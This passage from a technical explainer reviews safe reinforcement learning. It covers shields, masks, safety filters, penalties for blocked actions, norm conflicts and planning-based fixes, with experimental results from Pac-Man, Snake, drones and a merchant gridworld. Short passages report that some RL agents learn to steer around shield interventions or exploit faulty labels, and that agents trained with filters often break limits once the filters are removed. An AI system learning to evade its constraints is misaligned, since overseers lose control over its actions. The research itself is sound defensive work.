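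A preemptive shield, or mask, leaves the same gap because the agent never proposes the forbidden action. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show this for methods such as PPO, which give each action a score and turn the scores into probabilities. In their example, four actions have equal scores. If the agent takes the first action and gets a reward, training raises that action's score and lowers the other three. If a mask forbids the third action, training still lowers the scores of the second and fourth, but the third action's score doesn't change. The agent's behaviour without the mask therefore depends on where that score started, or on what a neural network has generalised from other states. Keeping speed usually works well on an open road, so the network may well give it a high score at a red light too.

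An untested estimate can also distort the values of earlier states. Ordinary Q-learning values a state by the highest estimate among its actions, so it would value this state at 40, although the car can get only 35 there. With a mask, the program should take the maximum over the permitted actions only.

The right action to record also depends on the learning algorithm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training value estimates on the executed action, because otherwise the estimates credit actions with results that those actions didn't produce. PPO, however, adjusts the probabilities of the agent's own choices, which don't include actions chosen by the shield. For methods like PPO, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, therefore store the action the agent proposed and treat the shield as part of the environment.

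A penalty on blocked proposals can be much smaller than a penalty on actual violations. Without a shield, the penalty has to exceed what the agent gains by breaking the norm. With a shield, the agent gains nothing by proposing to keep its speed, because the car brakes anyway and the agent receives the penalty. In theory, any penalty above zero is enough to make the agent propose braking itself. In practice, a very small penalty may not be enough, because errors in the agent's estimates of the two proposals' values can easily exceed the difference between them.

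*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared ways of recording a blocked action, using a simulated drone that had to hold its position. Averaged over five learning algorithms with ten runs each, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the replacement helped when the program chose the closest safe action, but it reduced performance when the program chose a safe action at random, which was often far from anything the agent would have done.

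As with other penalties, an agent can also avoid a penalty for blocked actions by going where faulty labels keep the shield from intervening. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that some common algorithms ignore such interventions completely, while others learn to avoid those that lower their reward. They suggest choosing an algorithm with which agents won't learn to get around their constraints.

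### When blocking speeds up learning

Blocking saves the agent from trying actions that have no effect. Huang and Ontañón measured this in a simple strategy game in which a worker gathers resources. To give an order, the agent must first select a map cell that contains one of its own units, and usually only two cells do. A random choice is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map and 0.35% of the time on a 24 × 24 map.

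With a mask over the invalid cells, the agents reached the target score of 40 on all four map sizes, using between 9% and 18% of their training steps. Without a mask, Huang and Ontañón tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid order. A penalty of 0.01 also led to a score of 40 on the smallest map, but none of the four settings averaged more than 1 point on the larger maps. The largest penalty led to a score of 0 even on the smallest map, apparently because it discouraged the agent from exploring. Invalid orders bring the agent no benefit, whereas norm violations often do, so the experiment shows how much searching a mask can save but not how well it works when violations benefit the agent.

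Blocking also keeps episodes from ending early. Suppose an agent has to walk ten steps along a cliff, and one of its four moves at each step takes it over the edge. Moving at random, it survives all ten steps only 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so it rarely sees what lies at the other end. With the fatal move blocked, it survives every time. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar task, in which an agent crosses slippery ground next to lava. Shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

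How much time this saves depends on whether the reward draws the agent towards danger. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated car trained on two tasks with and without a safety filter, the usual name in robotics for a shield that corrects actions after the agent proposes them. In one task, the car earned more reward by driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. The filter let the car act only if it could still stop safely afterwards. With the filter, the car learned much faster than without it and never touched the wall. In the other task, the car had to reach a goal among pillars. The shortest route was often clear, so the filter prevented collisions but hardly affected the speed of learning.

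An agent that ranks its actions for the shield can update several estimates from one step. In the grid-world experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, ranking three actions allowed up to four updates at once. In the larger grid, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best path. Penalties helped in the drone benchmark, however, so a designer should test agents with and without them.

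Könighofer and colleagues looked at both learning speed and what the agent had learned, using a two-player version of the game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake, and loses by crashing. The researchers trained deep Q-learning agents for 270,000 steps in four ways:

- without a shield
- with a shield that blocked moves carrying a collision risk above 1%
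- with the same shield and a reward of −100 for every blocked move
- with a shield that blocked only moves with a risk above 50%, and the same −100

They call the shields that give negative rewards "informed". They also used two reward schemes, one in which a cautious agent earned most of its points from apples and one in which a reckless agent earned 100 points for any win, including by cutting off its opponent. Under both schemes, all three shielded agents earned more during training than the unshielded one.

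### When blocking slows learning down

A shield that is too strict can keep the agent away from something it needs. The cautious snake earned slightly less in training with the informed 1% shield than with the informed 50% shield. The stricter shield stopped it from taking apples whenever there was even a small risk of a crash, which gave the other snake time to finish first.

More training doesn't solve this problem. The shield that always assumes a wet road, for example, never lets the car keep its speed six cells from a red light, so the car can't discover that this is safe on a dry road. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the extreme case, in which the program can verify only one or two safe actions in each state, so the agent has almost nothing to compare. It adds that unprotected agents may sometimes learn more about how their environment works, because they also see what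 unsafe actions do.

A shield learned from data can remain overcautious. It may block an action because there are too few observations of it, and blocking the action prevents further observations. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore also considers letting the agent explore actions that the current shield blocks. This can correct an overcautious shield, but it exposes the agent to the risks that the shield was meant to prevent.

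The choice of replacement affects what the agent explores. If the program always picks the closest safe action, the agent gathers a lot of experience at the edge of what is allowed and less elsewhere. If it always picks the same emergency action, such as full braking, the agent practices that action too much. Picking a random safe action spreads the experience more evenly. In the drone benchmark, random replacement led to a higher average reward than either the closest safe action or a mask. However, the mask for continuous actions could represent the safe range only as a simple box, which may have excluded many safe actions. The result is therefore weak evidence about masks in games, where the program can check each action separately.

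Checking actions also takes computing time. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with a filter that planned 20 steps ahead. They also penalised corrections and started each flight from a position where the filter could keep the drone safe. The drone reached 80% of its final return in a tenth of the steps that standard training took, and a return of 200 in 40% of the steps. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so the drone needed about half as much computing time as standard training to reach the first mark and about twice as much to reach the second.

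The safe starting positions account for part of the reduction in steps, since they sped up learning considerably in separate tests. The extra computing time from filtering matters less when each step is already slow. In a more detailed simulation that included the drone's software, filtering added only about 14% to the time per step.

### If the shield stays on

Oh and colleagues prove that a shield need not reduce the return an agent can eventually reach. The proof assumes that the shield is a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it could take the agent out of the largest safe set. Every policy that stays in that set is then still available, and every policy the agent learns behind the filter behaves like one of them. The best filtered policy is therefore as good as the best safe policy. The agent doesn't have to know that the filter exists, so when an action is blocked, it is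 enough to credit the proposed action with the result of its replacement. But the same filter has to stay on after training. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that block more than necessary, and it doesn't bound the learning time.

An agent that is given a filter only after training can behave badly even though it commits no violations. It may repeatedly push against a limit and be corrected by the filter, which engineers call "chattering". In the drone experiment, following the figure-of-eight route exactly would have taken the drone slightly outside the permitted area. A drone trained without a filter or penalties had a return of 222 out of 250 when it flew without the filter, but only 200 once the researchers added it. The best drone trained with the filter reached 214 and flew more smoothly. Penalising violations during ordinary training closed most of this gap, with a return of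 210. On a real drone, the best filtered training beat the best penalty training by only 1.4%.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) also found that agents shielded during training outperformed those shielded only afterwards. The difference isn't always large. When Könighofer and colleagues gave all four reckless snakes the 1% shield for 1,000 games, the one trained without a shield won 913 and the others won between 906 and 925, differences that could easily be chance. The snake can usually take another corridor when the shield closes one, whereas a drone that pushes against a limit throughout its flight has more to gain from learning about the filter.

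Recent work trains agents to work with the filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train with the same filter they use in competition. Because they experience what happens when it overrides them, they learn strategies that rarely trigger it. An opponent could otherwise exploit the moments when the filter takes control.

### If the shield comes off

Könighofer and colleagues also tested the reckless snakes without a shield. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each one won.

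| Training | Average reward without a shield | Wins without a shield | Wins with the 1% shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.1 | 870 | 913 |
| 1% shield, no feedback | 39.1 | 698 | 906 |
| 1% shield, −100 per blocked move | 60.3 | 776 | 919 |
| 50% shield, −100 per blocked move | 45.1 | 741 | 925 |

The snakes that had done better throughout training now did worse than the snake that had learned by crashing. The snake without feedback had never learned which moves to avoid, as expected from the Q-table example. Feedback helped, but even the best-informed snake won 94 fewer games than the one that had learned by crashing.

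The researchers suggest that the informed shield penalises moves that might lead to a crash several steps later, so the agent has more trouble connecting the penalty with the crash. The size of the penalty may also have contributed. Under the 1% shield, a move with a 2% risk received the same 100-point penalty as a move that was certain to end in a crash, so the snake couldn't use the penalty to learn which move was worse. It also had little practice at escaping from dangerous positions, because the shield had kept it out of them.

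Huang and Ontañón's agents failed less dramatically. After training with a mask, they scored 33.5 without it on the smallest map but only 17.4 on the largest, where they selected an empty cell about 150 times per game. They still far outscored the agents trained with penalties, which had barely learned to score on large maps. An agent trained with a mask can thus learn useful skills even if it never learns which actions to avoid.

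In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tried to train agents that would not need their filter. In their main test, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The filter limited how fast the agent could approach an obstacle, with a stricter limit at close range. The penalty grew with the size of the correction the filter would have to make. The table shows the share of 1,000 random environments in which each agent succeeded.

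| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The agent trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than an agent that had never had one. It had probably learned to head straight for the goal and let the filter steer it around obstacles. Adding the penalty solved most of this problem, but the penalty alone worked almost as well, and the difference (92.7% against 91.9%) is small enough to be chance. When the researchers trained agents with random disturbances to their movement, the gap grew to 91.7% against 87.6%, so the filter may also have made the agent more robust. More clearly, the filter prevented violations and sped up learning during training. Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid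 robot in simulation with both the filter and the penalty, and it avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs without a filter.

The drone results show how much the size of the penalty matters in practice:

| Weight of the correction penalty | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

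With the filter on, the first three drones look almost equally good, but an equal return shows only that a drone can still do its task. A designer who tested them only with the filter would probably choose the second drone, which could hardly fly the route without it. Even the drones with larger penalties broke the limits when they flew without the filter, though less often.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) offers some theoretical support for removing a shield after training. It derives safety guarantees for both training and later use without the shield, provided the agent is penalised for blocked actions during training. The loss of performance depends on how often the shield would have blocked the best policy. But the snake and drone results show that such a penalty doesn't reliably teach the constraint in practice.

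A designer who plans to remove a shield should therefore penalise blocked proposals and regularly test the agent without the shield in a simulator, as Könighofer and colleagues did every 10,000 steps. If violations would be unacceptable in use, the shield has to stay on. An agent that keeps learning after the shield is gone also needs a larger penalty, because it can now gain from breaking the norm.

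## What happens when every available action breaks a norm?

The "pacifist" merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but the only way to the market leads through one. If bandits attack, it can unload its goods, fight or try to escape. All three actions violate the norm because the merchant is already in the dangerous area. This is a normative deadlock. Only unloading complies with the merchant's other norm, which is to negotiate if attacked.

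That second norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after a violation. Logicians often use the example of "gentle murder", which combines a duty not to kill with a duty to kill gently if one does kill. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives a more everyday example. A car must keep at least 10 metres from the vehicles in front of and behind it. If the vehicle behind comes closer than that, the car must slow down to leave more space in front. Another driver can cause the violation, so even a faultless agent needs norms for what to do after one.

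An agent can reach a deadlock even when its norms don't conflict. The merchant can enter as few dangerous areas as possible and also negotiate whenever bandits attack, so it can do its best on both norms at once. Neufeld and colleagues therefore note that ranking one norm above the other makes no difference. Ranking matters when norms do compete, such as Pac-Man's duties to eat a ghost early and to eat none.

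### Why one formula is not enough

A designer could try to join the merchant's norms into a single temporal-logic formula:

always (not in danger) and always (if in danger and attacked, then negotiate)

The table shows which journeys satisfy each part.

| Journey | First part | Second part | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters no dangerous area | True | True | True |
| Enters one and negotiates | False | True | False |
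| Enters one and fights | False | False | False |
| Enters two and fights in both | False | False | False |

The second part makes no difference to the result. A merchant that stays out of danger satisfies it automatically, and a merchant that enters a dangerous area has already made the whole formula false. Neufeld and colleagues proved that the same is true of any duty and its contrary-to-duty obligation, as long as no other norm conflicts with them. After the first violation, the merchant has no incentive under the formula to negotiate instead of fighting, or to avoid the next dangerous area.

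If the merchant can stay near its home, it can satisfy the formula only by never leaving. If it has to keep moving towards the market, nothing it does can satisfy the formula. The starting state is then outside the safe set, so a strict shield blocks every action. A probabilistic shield with a relative threshold would allow every action, because all of them are certain to lead to a violation.

Neufeld and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement, under which a violation is acceptable if the agent fulfils the resulting contrary-to-duty obligation. They showed that this usually amounts to deleting the first norm. The merchant's best route then goes through both dangerous areas, because the merchant may enter them freely if it hands over its goods each time. The weaker requirement could suit a contract that allows late delivery for a fee, but in the gentle murder case it would permit any killing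 done gently.

Neufeld and colleagues worked out these routes by hand because the shielding tool they wanted to use was still under development. The failures follow from the formulas, so better training would not fix them.

Their formulas also had trouble describing actions, because the labels covered only states. They had to express "unload" as "carrying goods now and carrying none on the next step". Under a literal reading, a merchant that enters a dangerous area with no goods violates the duty whatever it does. Neufeld and colleagues point out a similar problem with their ban on extracting wood, which they wrote as a ban on being at a tree on one step and at a piece of wood on the next. That formula would also stop the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell that already had wood in it.

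### Picking the lesser evil

The normative supervisor doesn't need a single formula that is true or false of the whole journey. When no action complies, it counts how many norms each action violates and passes on the actions with the fewest violations. When bandits attack the merchant, the count looks like this:

| Action | "Stay out of danger" | "Negotiate if attacked" | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
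| Unload the goods | Broken | Kept | 1 |
| Fight | Broken | Broken | 2 |
| Try to escape | Broken | Broken | 2 |

The supervisor therefore allows only unloading. In the test by Neufeld and colleagues, the supervised merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area and took the safer route around the second.

The supervisor has to keep running while the agent is in use. Neufeld wanted an agent that could learn the same behaviour, but the first version of norm-guided reinforcement learning failed on this example. The agent gets a penalty of 1 whether a step breaks one norm or several, so fighting and unloading get the same penalty. The merchant then chooses by task reward, and it fights because that lets it keep its goods. It still avoids the second dangerous area, where it has a compliant alternative.

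Neufeld's solution, violation counting, adds a step between the norms and the task. In the table, the task values are invented and γ is 0.9. Fighting and unloading are both assumed to get the merchant out of the area at once. A failed escape leaves the merchant under attack for one more step.

| Action | Norm value | Violations on this step | Task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unload the goods | −1 | 1 | 60 |
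| Fight | −1 | 2 | 110 |
| Try to escape | −1.9 | 2 | 54 |

The merchant first keeps the actions with the highest norm value, unloading and fighting. It then chooses unloading, which has fewer violations. It would compare task values only if several actions were still tied. With the violation count added, the trained merchant correctly unloaded its goods in the first area and avoided the second. The count takes no extra reasoning because the theorem prover already works out which norms an action violates.

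However, the agent uses the count only to break ties in norm value. If fighting made a later violation even slightly less likely, it would have the higher norm value, and the merchant would fight. If a neural network estimated these values, small errors could also turn a tie into a difference, and the agent would not use the count. Neufeld tested the method on small maps with a table of Q-values, where exact ties are possible.

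### A separate penalty for each norm

A normative restraining bolt can give the two norms different penalties. Neufeld and colleagues set them by hand at 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload when attacked. The merchant then behaved correctly in both areas.

Once bandits attack, the merchant incurs the first penalty whether it fights or unloads its goods, so raising that penalty from 5 to 500 would not make it unload. Only the second penalty differs between the two actions. To make the merchant unload, that penalty has to exceed what the merchant gains by keeping its goods.

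The penalties set by hand were 1.7 to 1.8 times the calculated minimums of 2.9 and 67.7, which left some room for errors in the agent's estimates.

Neufeld and colleagues tested a contrary-to-duty obligation in their 5 × 18 Pac-Man maze. Pac-Man was subject to both the hungry and the vegan norm, and if he ate a ghost, he had to stop for a turn. The table gives averages per game for agents trained with deep Q-learning (DQN) and with PPO.

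| Agent | Ghosts eaten | Failures to stop afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without norms | 3.71 | 3.43 |
| PPO without norms | 3.64 | 3.39 |
| DQN with all three norms | 0.86 | 0 |
| PPO with all three norms | 1.10 | 0.0032 |

Part of the improvement comes from the agents eating fewer ghosts, so they have to stop less often. But they also became much more likely to stop after eating one. Without norms, they failed to stop after about 93% of the ghosts they ate. With norms, the PPO agent failed after about 0.3%, and the DQN agent never failed. These are averages over 20 trained policies per algorithm, with 10,000 games per policy, so the results are unlikely to be luck.

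Pac-Man loses little more by stopping than the one point he loses on every step, whereas the merchant has to give up everything it is carrying. The result therefore shows that deep learning can handle a duty triggered by a violation, but not that it can reliably enforce one that requires the agent to give up a lot.

### Breaking a norm now to avoid two violations later

So far, the merchant has only had to choose the least bad action when every available action breaks a norm. Neufeld also tested whether it would break a norm voluntarily if this prevented more violations later. The test map has four dangerous areas, and the merchant has to cross the first. It can then enter the second and have a clear way to the market afterward, or go around the second and have to cross the other two.

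The merchant trained with violation counting entered the second area. It crossed two dangerous areas instead of three, and negotiated each time bandits attacked. The supervisor would have sent it around the second area and into the other two.

The merchant chose this route because it compares norm values, which include later violations, before it counts the violations on the current step. Neufeld defends this order because an agent that minimizes violations at each step may commit more overall. If the norm protects people from harm and each violation does similar damage, fewer total violations are better.

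There are also good reasons to comply now. The later violations are only predicted, whereas the present one is certain. Suppose the merchant learned its route when both later areas were always dangerous, but each now has only a 40% chance of being dangerous. Going around the second area would lead to 0.8 further violations on average, compared with one for entering it, but a merchant with a fixed policy would still enter. The violations may also affect different people, and someone whose property the merchant crosses today may not accept sparing two strangers tomorrow as a justification.

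An early violation is also harder to justify to an observer. To explain the merchant's detour into danger, an engineer has to show what would probably have happened on the other route, and a record of the current step doesn't include that. In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) describe a supervisor that explains its choices, but they leave this kind of explanation to future work.

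Discounting can also reverse the decision. If both later violations are about the same number of steps away, together they outweigh one violation now only if they are at most 6 steps away at γ = 0.9, or 68 steps at γ = 0.99.

Neufeld's agent minimises the number of steps on which it breaks any norm, rather than the number of violations, because a step that breaks three norms has the same penalty as a step that breaks one. Leaving discounting aside, the agent therefore prefers a route with three violations on one step to a route with two violations on separate steps.

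A penalty of 1 for each violation would correct this. It would also make the merchant unload, because fighting would incur a penalty of 2. Neufeld considers penalties that grow with the extent of the violation, but warns that the designer would again have to search for the right sizes. Under a strict ranking, however, a designer willing to treat all violations as equal doesn't need to search, because only the relative sizes of the penalties matter.

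### Are all violations equally serious?

Counting violations treats them all as equally serious. This doesn't affect the choice in the merchant's case, because fighting breaks every norm that unloading breaks and one more, so unloading is preferable however the two norms are weighted. The assumption matters when each action breaks a norm that the other doesn't.

Neufeld and van Berkel describe such a case. A taxi is taking a passenger to a hotel in the east when a hurricane begins, and the nearest shelter is in the west. The taxi has a duty to be at its destination and, if it isn't there, to head towards it. It also has a duty to be somewhere safe and, if it isn't, to head towards safety. It can't reach either place in one step, so it breaks both main duties whichever way it drives.

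| Direction | At destination | Towards destination | At safety | Towards safety | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | Broken | Kept | Broken | Broken | 3 |
| West | Broken | Broken | Broken | Kept | 3 |

The number of broken norms is tied, so the program compares the values behind them. Because the designer has ranked safety above duty to the passenger, the taxi drives west.

The program considers these values only when actions tie on the number of norms they break. Suppose the designer adds a norm that the taxi must follow the passenger's directions, and the passenger asks to go east. Driving west now breaks four norms and driving east still breaks three, so the taxi drives away from the shelter. A minor norm has outweighed safety, even though the ranking of values is unchanged. Writing the same duty twice would have the same effect, so the result depends on how finely the designer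 divides the norms.

In their tests, Neufeld and van Berkel avoided this conflict with an exception that, during an emergency, suspended the duty to be at the destination. Over 100 episodes, the supervised taxi always headed towards safety when it had to, whereas the unsupervised taxi failed to do so on about seven steps per episode. But the share of passengers the supervised taxi delivered fell from 98% to 55%, partly because it sometimes waited in a safe place until the episode ended.

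The priorities between rules in the original supervisor don't solve the problem either. They apply when one rule requires what another forbids. "Be at the hotel" and "be at the shelter" don't contradict each other in this way, even though the taxi can't do both. Neufeld suggests giving violations different weights in such cases, but has not yet developed the idea.

Dilemmas of this kind are common in moral philosophy. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. An agent that minimizes deaths will divert the tram, but one that minimizes only its own acts of killing won't. In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) built environments based on such dilemmas and found important limitations in existing safe reinforcement learning methods.

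Restraining bolts already give each norm its own penalty, but penalties that deter violations well may still lead to a bad choice when every available action breaks a norm. If two actions are equally good for the task and each breaks a different norm, the agent breaks the norm with the smaller penalty. If each penalty is only just large enough to deter violations, the agent may commit a serious violation instead of a minor one, because the serious one usually earns less task reward and so needs a smaller penalty.

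## Which approach leaves fewer violations, and at what cost?

Vegan Pac-Man is the closest thing to a common test for norms, because researchers have tried penalties, supervisors and planning programs on it. Neufeld and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between their penalty-trained agents and two planning methods. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) introduced "policy fixes", which correct an agent after training. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) built the same kind of planning into agents with neural networks, to teach them norms on the fly.

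The table gives averages per game in the 5 × 18 maze. The vegetarian norms here permit blue ghosts and forbid orange ones.

| Agent | Vegan: ghosts eaten | Vegan: score | Vegan: wins | Vegetarian: orange ghosts eaten | Vegetarian: score | Vegetarian: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN without norms | 3.71 | 1,490 | 84% | 1.85 | 1,490 | 84% |
| DQN with penalties | 0.009 | 869 | 93% | 0.053 | 1,214 | 90% |
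| PPO with penalties | 0.005 | 839 | 89% | 0.024 | 963 | 88% |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 89% | 0.03 | 1,139 | 88% |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 88% | 0.05 | 900 | 74% |

Under the vegan norm, the agents with penalties did better than the others on every measure, except that the PPO agent only tied with OFTEN-DEEPRL on wins. The DQN agent with penalties ate one ghost about every 112 games, compared with one every 17 for OFTEN-DEEPRL and one every 5 for the agent with policy fixes.

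The vegetarian results are less clear. OFTEN-DEEPRL committed fewer violations than the DQN agent with penalties, but scored about 74 points lower. That is roughly 3,000 points per violation avoided, so which agent is better depends on whether sparing an orange ghost is worth that much. The PPO agent had the fewest violations, but it rarely ate blue ghosts, even though it was allowed to.

The penalty agents had some advantages in this comparison. Neufeld and colleagues gave them more training steps than the planning methods used, and first tried 100 penalty settings for each set of norms. However, they trained new agents with the chosen penalties and measured those, because the best result in a search is partly luck. For the two planning methods, they used Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' published figures.

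### How much of the lost score is due to the norm

The vegan DQN agent scored 621 fewer points per game than the agent without norms, which earned about 742 points by eating ghosts. Without those points, the agent without norms would have scored 748, less than the 867 the vegan agent earned from food and winning. The vegan agent also won more often, perhaps because an agent that hunts ghosts is often close to one when the ghost stops being scared.

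A vegan Pac-Man can score at most 995 in this maze, and the DQN agent averaged 87% of that. The unguided agent averaged 83% of its own maximum, 1,795. So the penalties did not make Pac-Man worse at the part of the game that the norm allows.

Finding the right penalty can take far more computation than training the agent. The vegan DQN agent needed 2.5 million training steps, but the search for its penalty involved 500 agents and 1.25 billion steps. At the speed Neufeld and colleagues report, that search takes about 310 hours on one processor core. A designer with a single norm could skip most of it, but conflicting norms make it harder to avoid.

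### Planning the smallest correction

Adam and Eiter address norms that appear only after an agent has been trained. In their example, a self-driving car obeys every traffic rule but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Retraining takes time, so they propose using a planner to keep the car in service until a new policy is ready.

The planner uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy them. For Pac-Man, the rules describe the maze, the moves that Pac-Man and the ghosts can make, and what counts as a violation. Before each move, the planner does the following:

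1. It generates plans for Pac-Man's next k moves.
2. For each plan, it goes through every way the ghosts could move and finds the worst total penalty.
3. It keeps the plans with the lowest worst-case penalty.
4. From these, it picks the plan that stays closest to the trained agent's own ranking of actions.

Pac-Man makes the first move of that plan, and the planner starts again from the new state.

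Suppose a scared ghost is two cells north of Pac-Man, there are no walls nearby, and the planner looks two moves ahead. The ranking in the table is invented.

| Plan | Rank by the agent's preferences | Ghosts eaten in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| North, north | 1 | 1 |
| East, north | 2 | 1 |
| East, east | 3 | 0 |
| South, south | 4 | 0 |

The second plan fails because the ghost could move east and then south, into the cell Pac-Man is entering, so the planner selects going east twice. Adam and Eiter call the result a fix rather than a new policy because the planner overrides the agent's preferences only as far as the norm requires.

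Sometimes every plan violates a norm. In their experiments, Adam and Eiter therefore combined steps 3 and 4 into one score, in which a violation weighs more than the agent's preferences. The agent can then always act, even in a normative deadlock.

### What looking further ahead is worth

With k = 1, the planner checks only the next move, and Adam and Eiter point out that it then amounts to the normative supervisor. Their experiments can therefore show how much a supervisor loses by not planning.

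They measured this in a game called Gardener, where an agent crosses a 100 × 100 grid and should not kill any living thing on the way. Plants stay still and frogs move at random. To save time, the planner considers only a window around the agent, here with a radius of three cells.

| Moves planned ahead | Plants killed (maps without frogs) | Time per move | Plants and frogs killed (maps with both) | Time per move |
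|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 11.2 | under 1 ms | 6.8 | 47 ms |
| 1 | 6.0 | 179 ms | 3.3 | 284 ms |
| 2 | 5.4 | 182 ms | 2.9 | 297 ms |
| 4 | 3.5 | 198 ms | 1.7 | 469 ms |
| 6 | 3.5 | 283 ms | 1.5 | 1,438 ms |

Checking one move prevented about half of the deaths, and planning four moves prevented about half of the remainder. On the maps without frogs, six moves were no better than four, presumably because the planner's view did not reach that far. With a view radius of five cells, six-move plans cut the number of plants killed to 2.7.

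Frogs make planning much slower because the planner has to consider every path they could take. With the larger window and six-move plans, planning took 6.5 seconds per move, and the agent killed at least as many plants and frogs as with the smaller window.

In Pac-Man, the benefit depended on the maze. Adam and Eiter tested an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts, running 1,000 games for each setting with a window of five cells.

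| Maze | Moves planned ahead | Ghosts eaten | Wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 11, 2 ghosts | No planner | 1.65 | 92% | 1,559 |
| 20 × 11, 2 ghosts | 1 | 0.02 | 91% | 1,209 |
| 20 × 11, 2 ghosts | 6 | 0.02 | 95% | 1,257 |
| 28 × 27, 4 ghosts | No planner | 2.28 | 81% | 2,581 |
| 28 × 27, 4 ghosts | 1 | 0.09 | 78% | 2,023 |
| 28 × 27, 4 ghosts | 6 | 0.03 | 88% | 2,212 |

With two ghosts, planning one move ahead was enough to comply with the norm. With four ghosts, planning further ahead cut violations by two thirds, and Pac-Man won more games than he had without any norm. The planner averaged at most 54 milliseconds per move.

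The private road is still a problem with a limited horizon, because a planner that looks six moves ahead turns the car away only six moves before the entrance, rather than at the start of the trip.

Policy fixes also work outside games. Adam and Eiter applied them to a network router that decides which data to keep in its small memory. One norm forbade keeping news for more than 10 time steps, and another forbade deleting recent government content. In four of five simulations, the planner removed at least 90% of the violations. In the fifth, violations fell only from 366 to 140, because so many requests for government content came in that the memory overflowed and the router had to delete some of it. The router found requested data in its memory less often in only one of the five simulations.

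### The same method in two mazes

Agents with policy fixes still ate 0.02 ghosts per game in Adam and Eiter's 20 × 11 maze and 0.19 in the 5 × 18 maze, almost ten times as many. The penalty agents ate 0.009, so the two methods look nearly equal if the first figure is used for comparison, but differ by a factor of about twenty if the second is used.

Several things changed at once. Neufeld and colleagues say ghosts are easier to avoid in the larger maze. The underlying agent also differed, since the 0.19 comes from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' version, which corrects a neural network. The agent with policy fixes also learned its policy without the norm, so it may keep heading into places where scared ghosts can trap it.

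This last explanation would also fit the results for OFTEN-DEEPRL, which brings the norm into learning and left about a third as many vegan violations as policy fixes. But no experiment has separated these causes. All three methods come from overlapping groups at TU Wien, so a comparison by outsiders would be valuable.

Both planning methods require the designer to supply an abstract model of how the game works, whereas the penalty agents require only a formula for each violation and the labels it mentions. The planning methods also handle only norms that apply at every moment, such as never eating a ghost, so Neufeld and colleagues could not compare the methods on norms with deadlines.

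### When a low count is misleading

Only the penalty agents have results on the harder norms, and those results depend heavily on the learning algorithm. When the hungry and vegan norms apply together, the agent should ideally eat one ghost per game, early on.

| Agent | Hungry violations | Ghosts eaten | Wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, hungry and vegan | 0.036 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| DQN, hungry and vegan | 0.406 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |

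DQN performed poorly overall, although it looks better when judged by the number of ghosts eaten. It broke the hungry norm in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In at least half of the games it did neither, which is possible only if the game ended before Pac-Man reached 100 points. Those games count as compliant with both norms because Pac-Man scored so few points.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN, because Neufeld and colleagues had tuned these penalties for PPO. DQN won 77% of its games with the third norm added (stop for a turn after eating a ghost) and the penalties chosen for that set of norms. An additional norm should not make the game easier, so the earlier failure was probably due more to unstable training than to the norms.

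Agents that learned from images ate the fewest ghosts under the vegan norm, 0.0009 per game, or about one in every 1,100 games. They scored 837 points, about the same as PPO. They did worse on the vegetarian norms, eating 0.10 orange ghosts per game, because the two ghost colours are very pale when the ghosts are scared.

### A supervisor, a penalty, or both

Neufeld directly compared using a supervisor with building norms into training, on the same agents and mazes. The agents trained for 9,000 games in the 5 × 3 maze. In the 20 × 11 maze, they trained for 300 games with a simpler method that relies on hand-picked features. The supervisor was active only during the 1,000 test games.

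| Design | 5 × 3: wins | 5 × 3: score | 5 × 3: ghosts eaten | 20 × 11: wins | 20 × 11: score | 20 × 11: ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1.669 |
| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 | 91.1% | 1,216 | 0.043 |
| Norms in training only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 | 91.9% | 1,228 | 0.034 |
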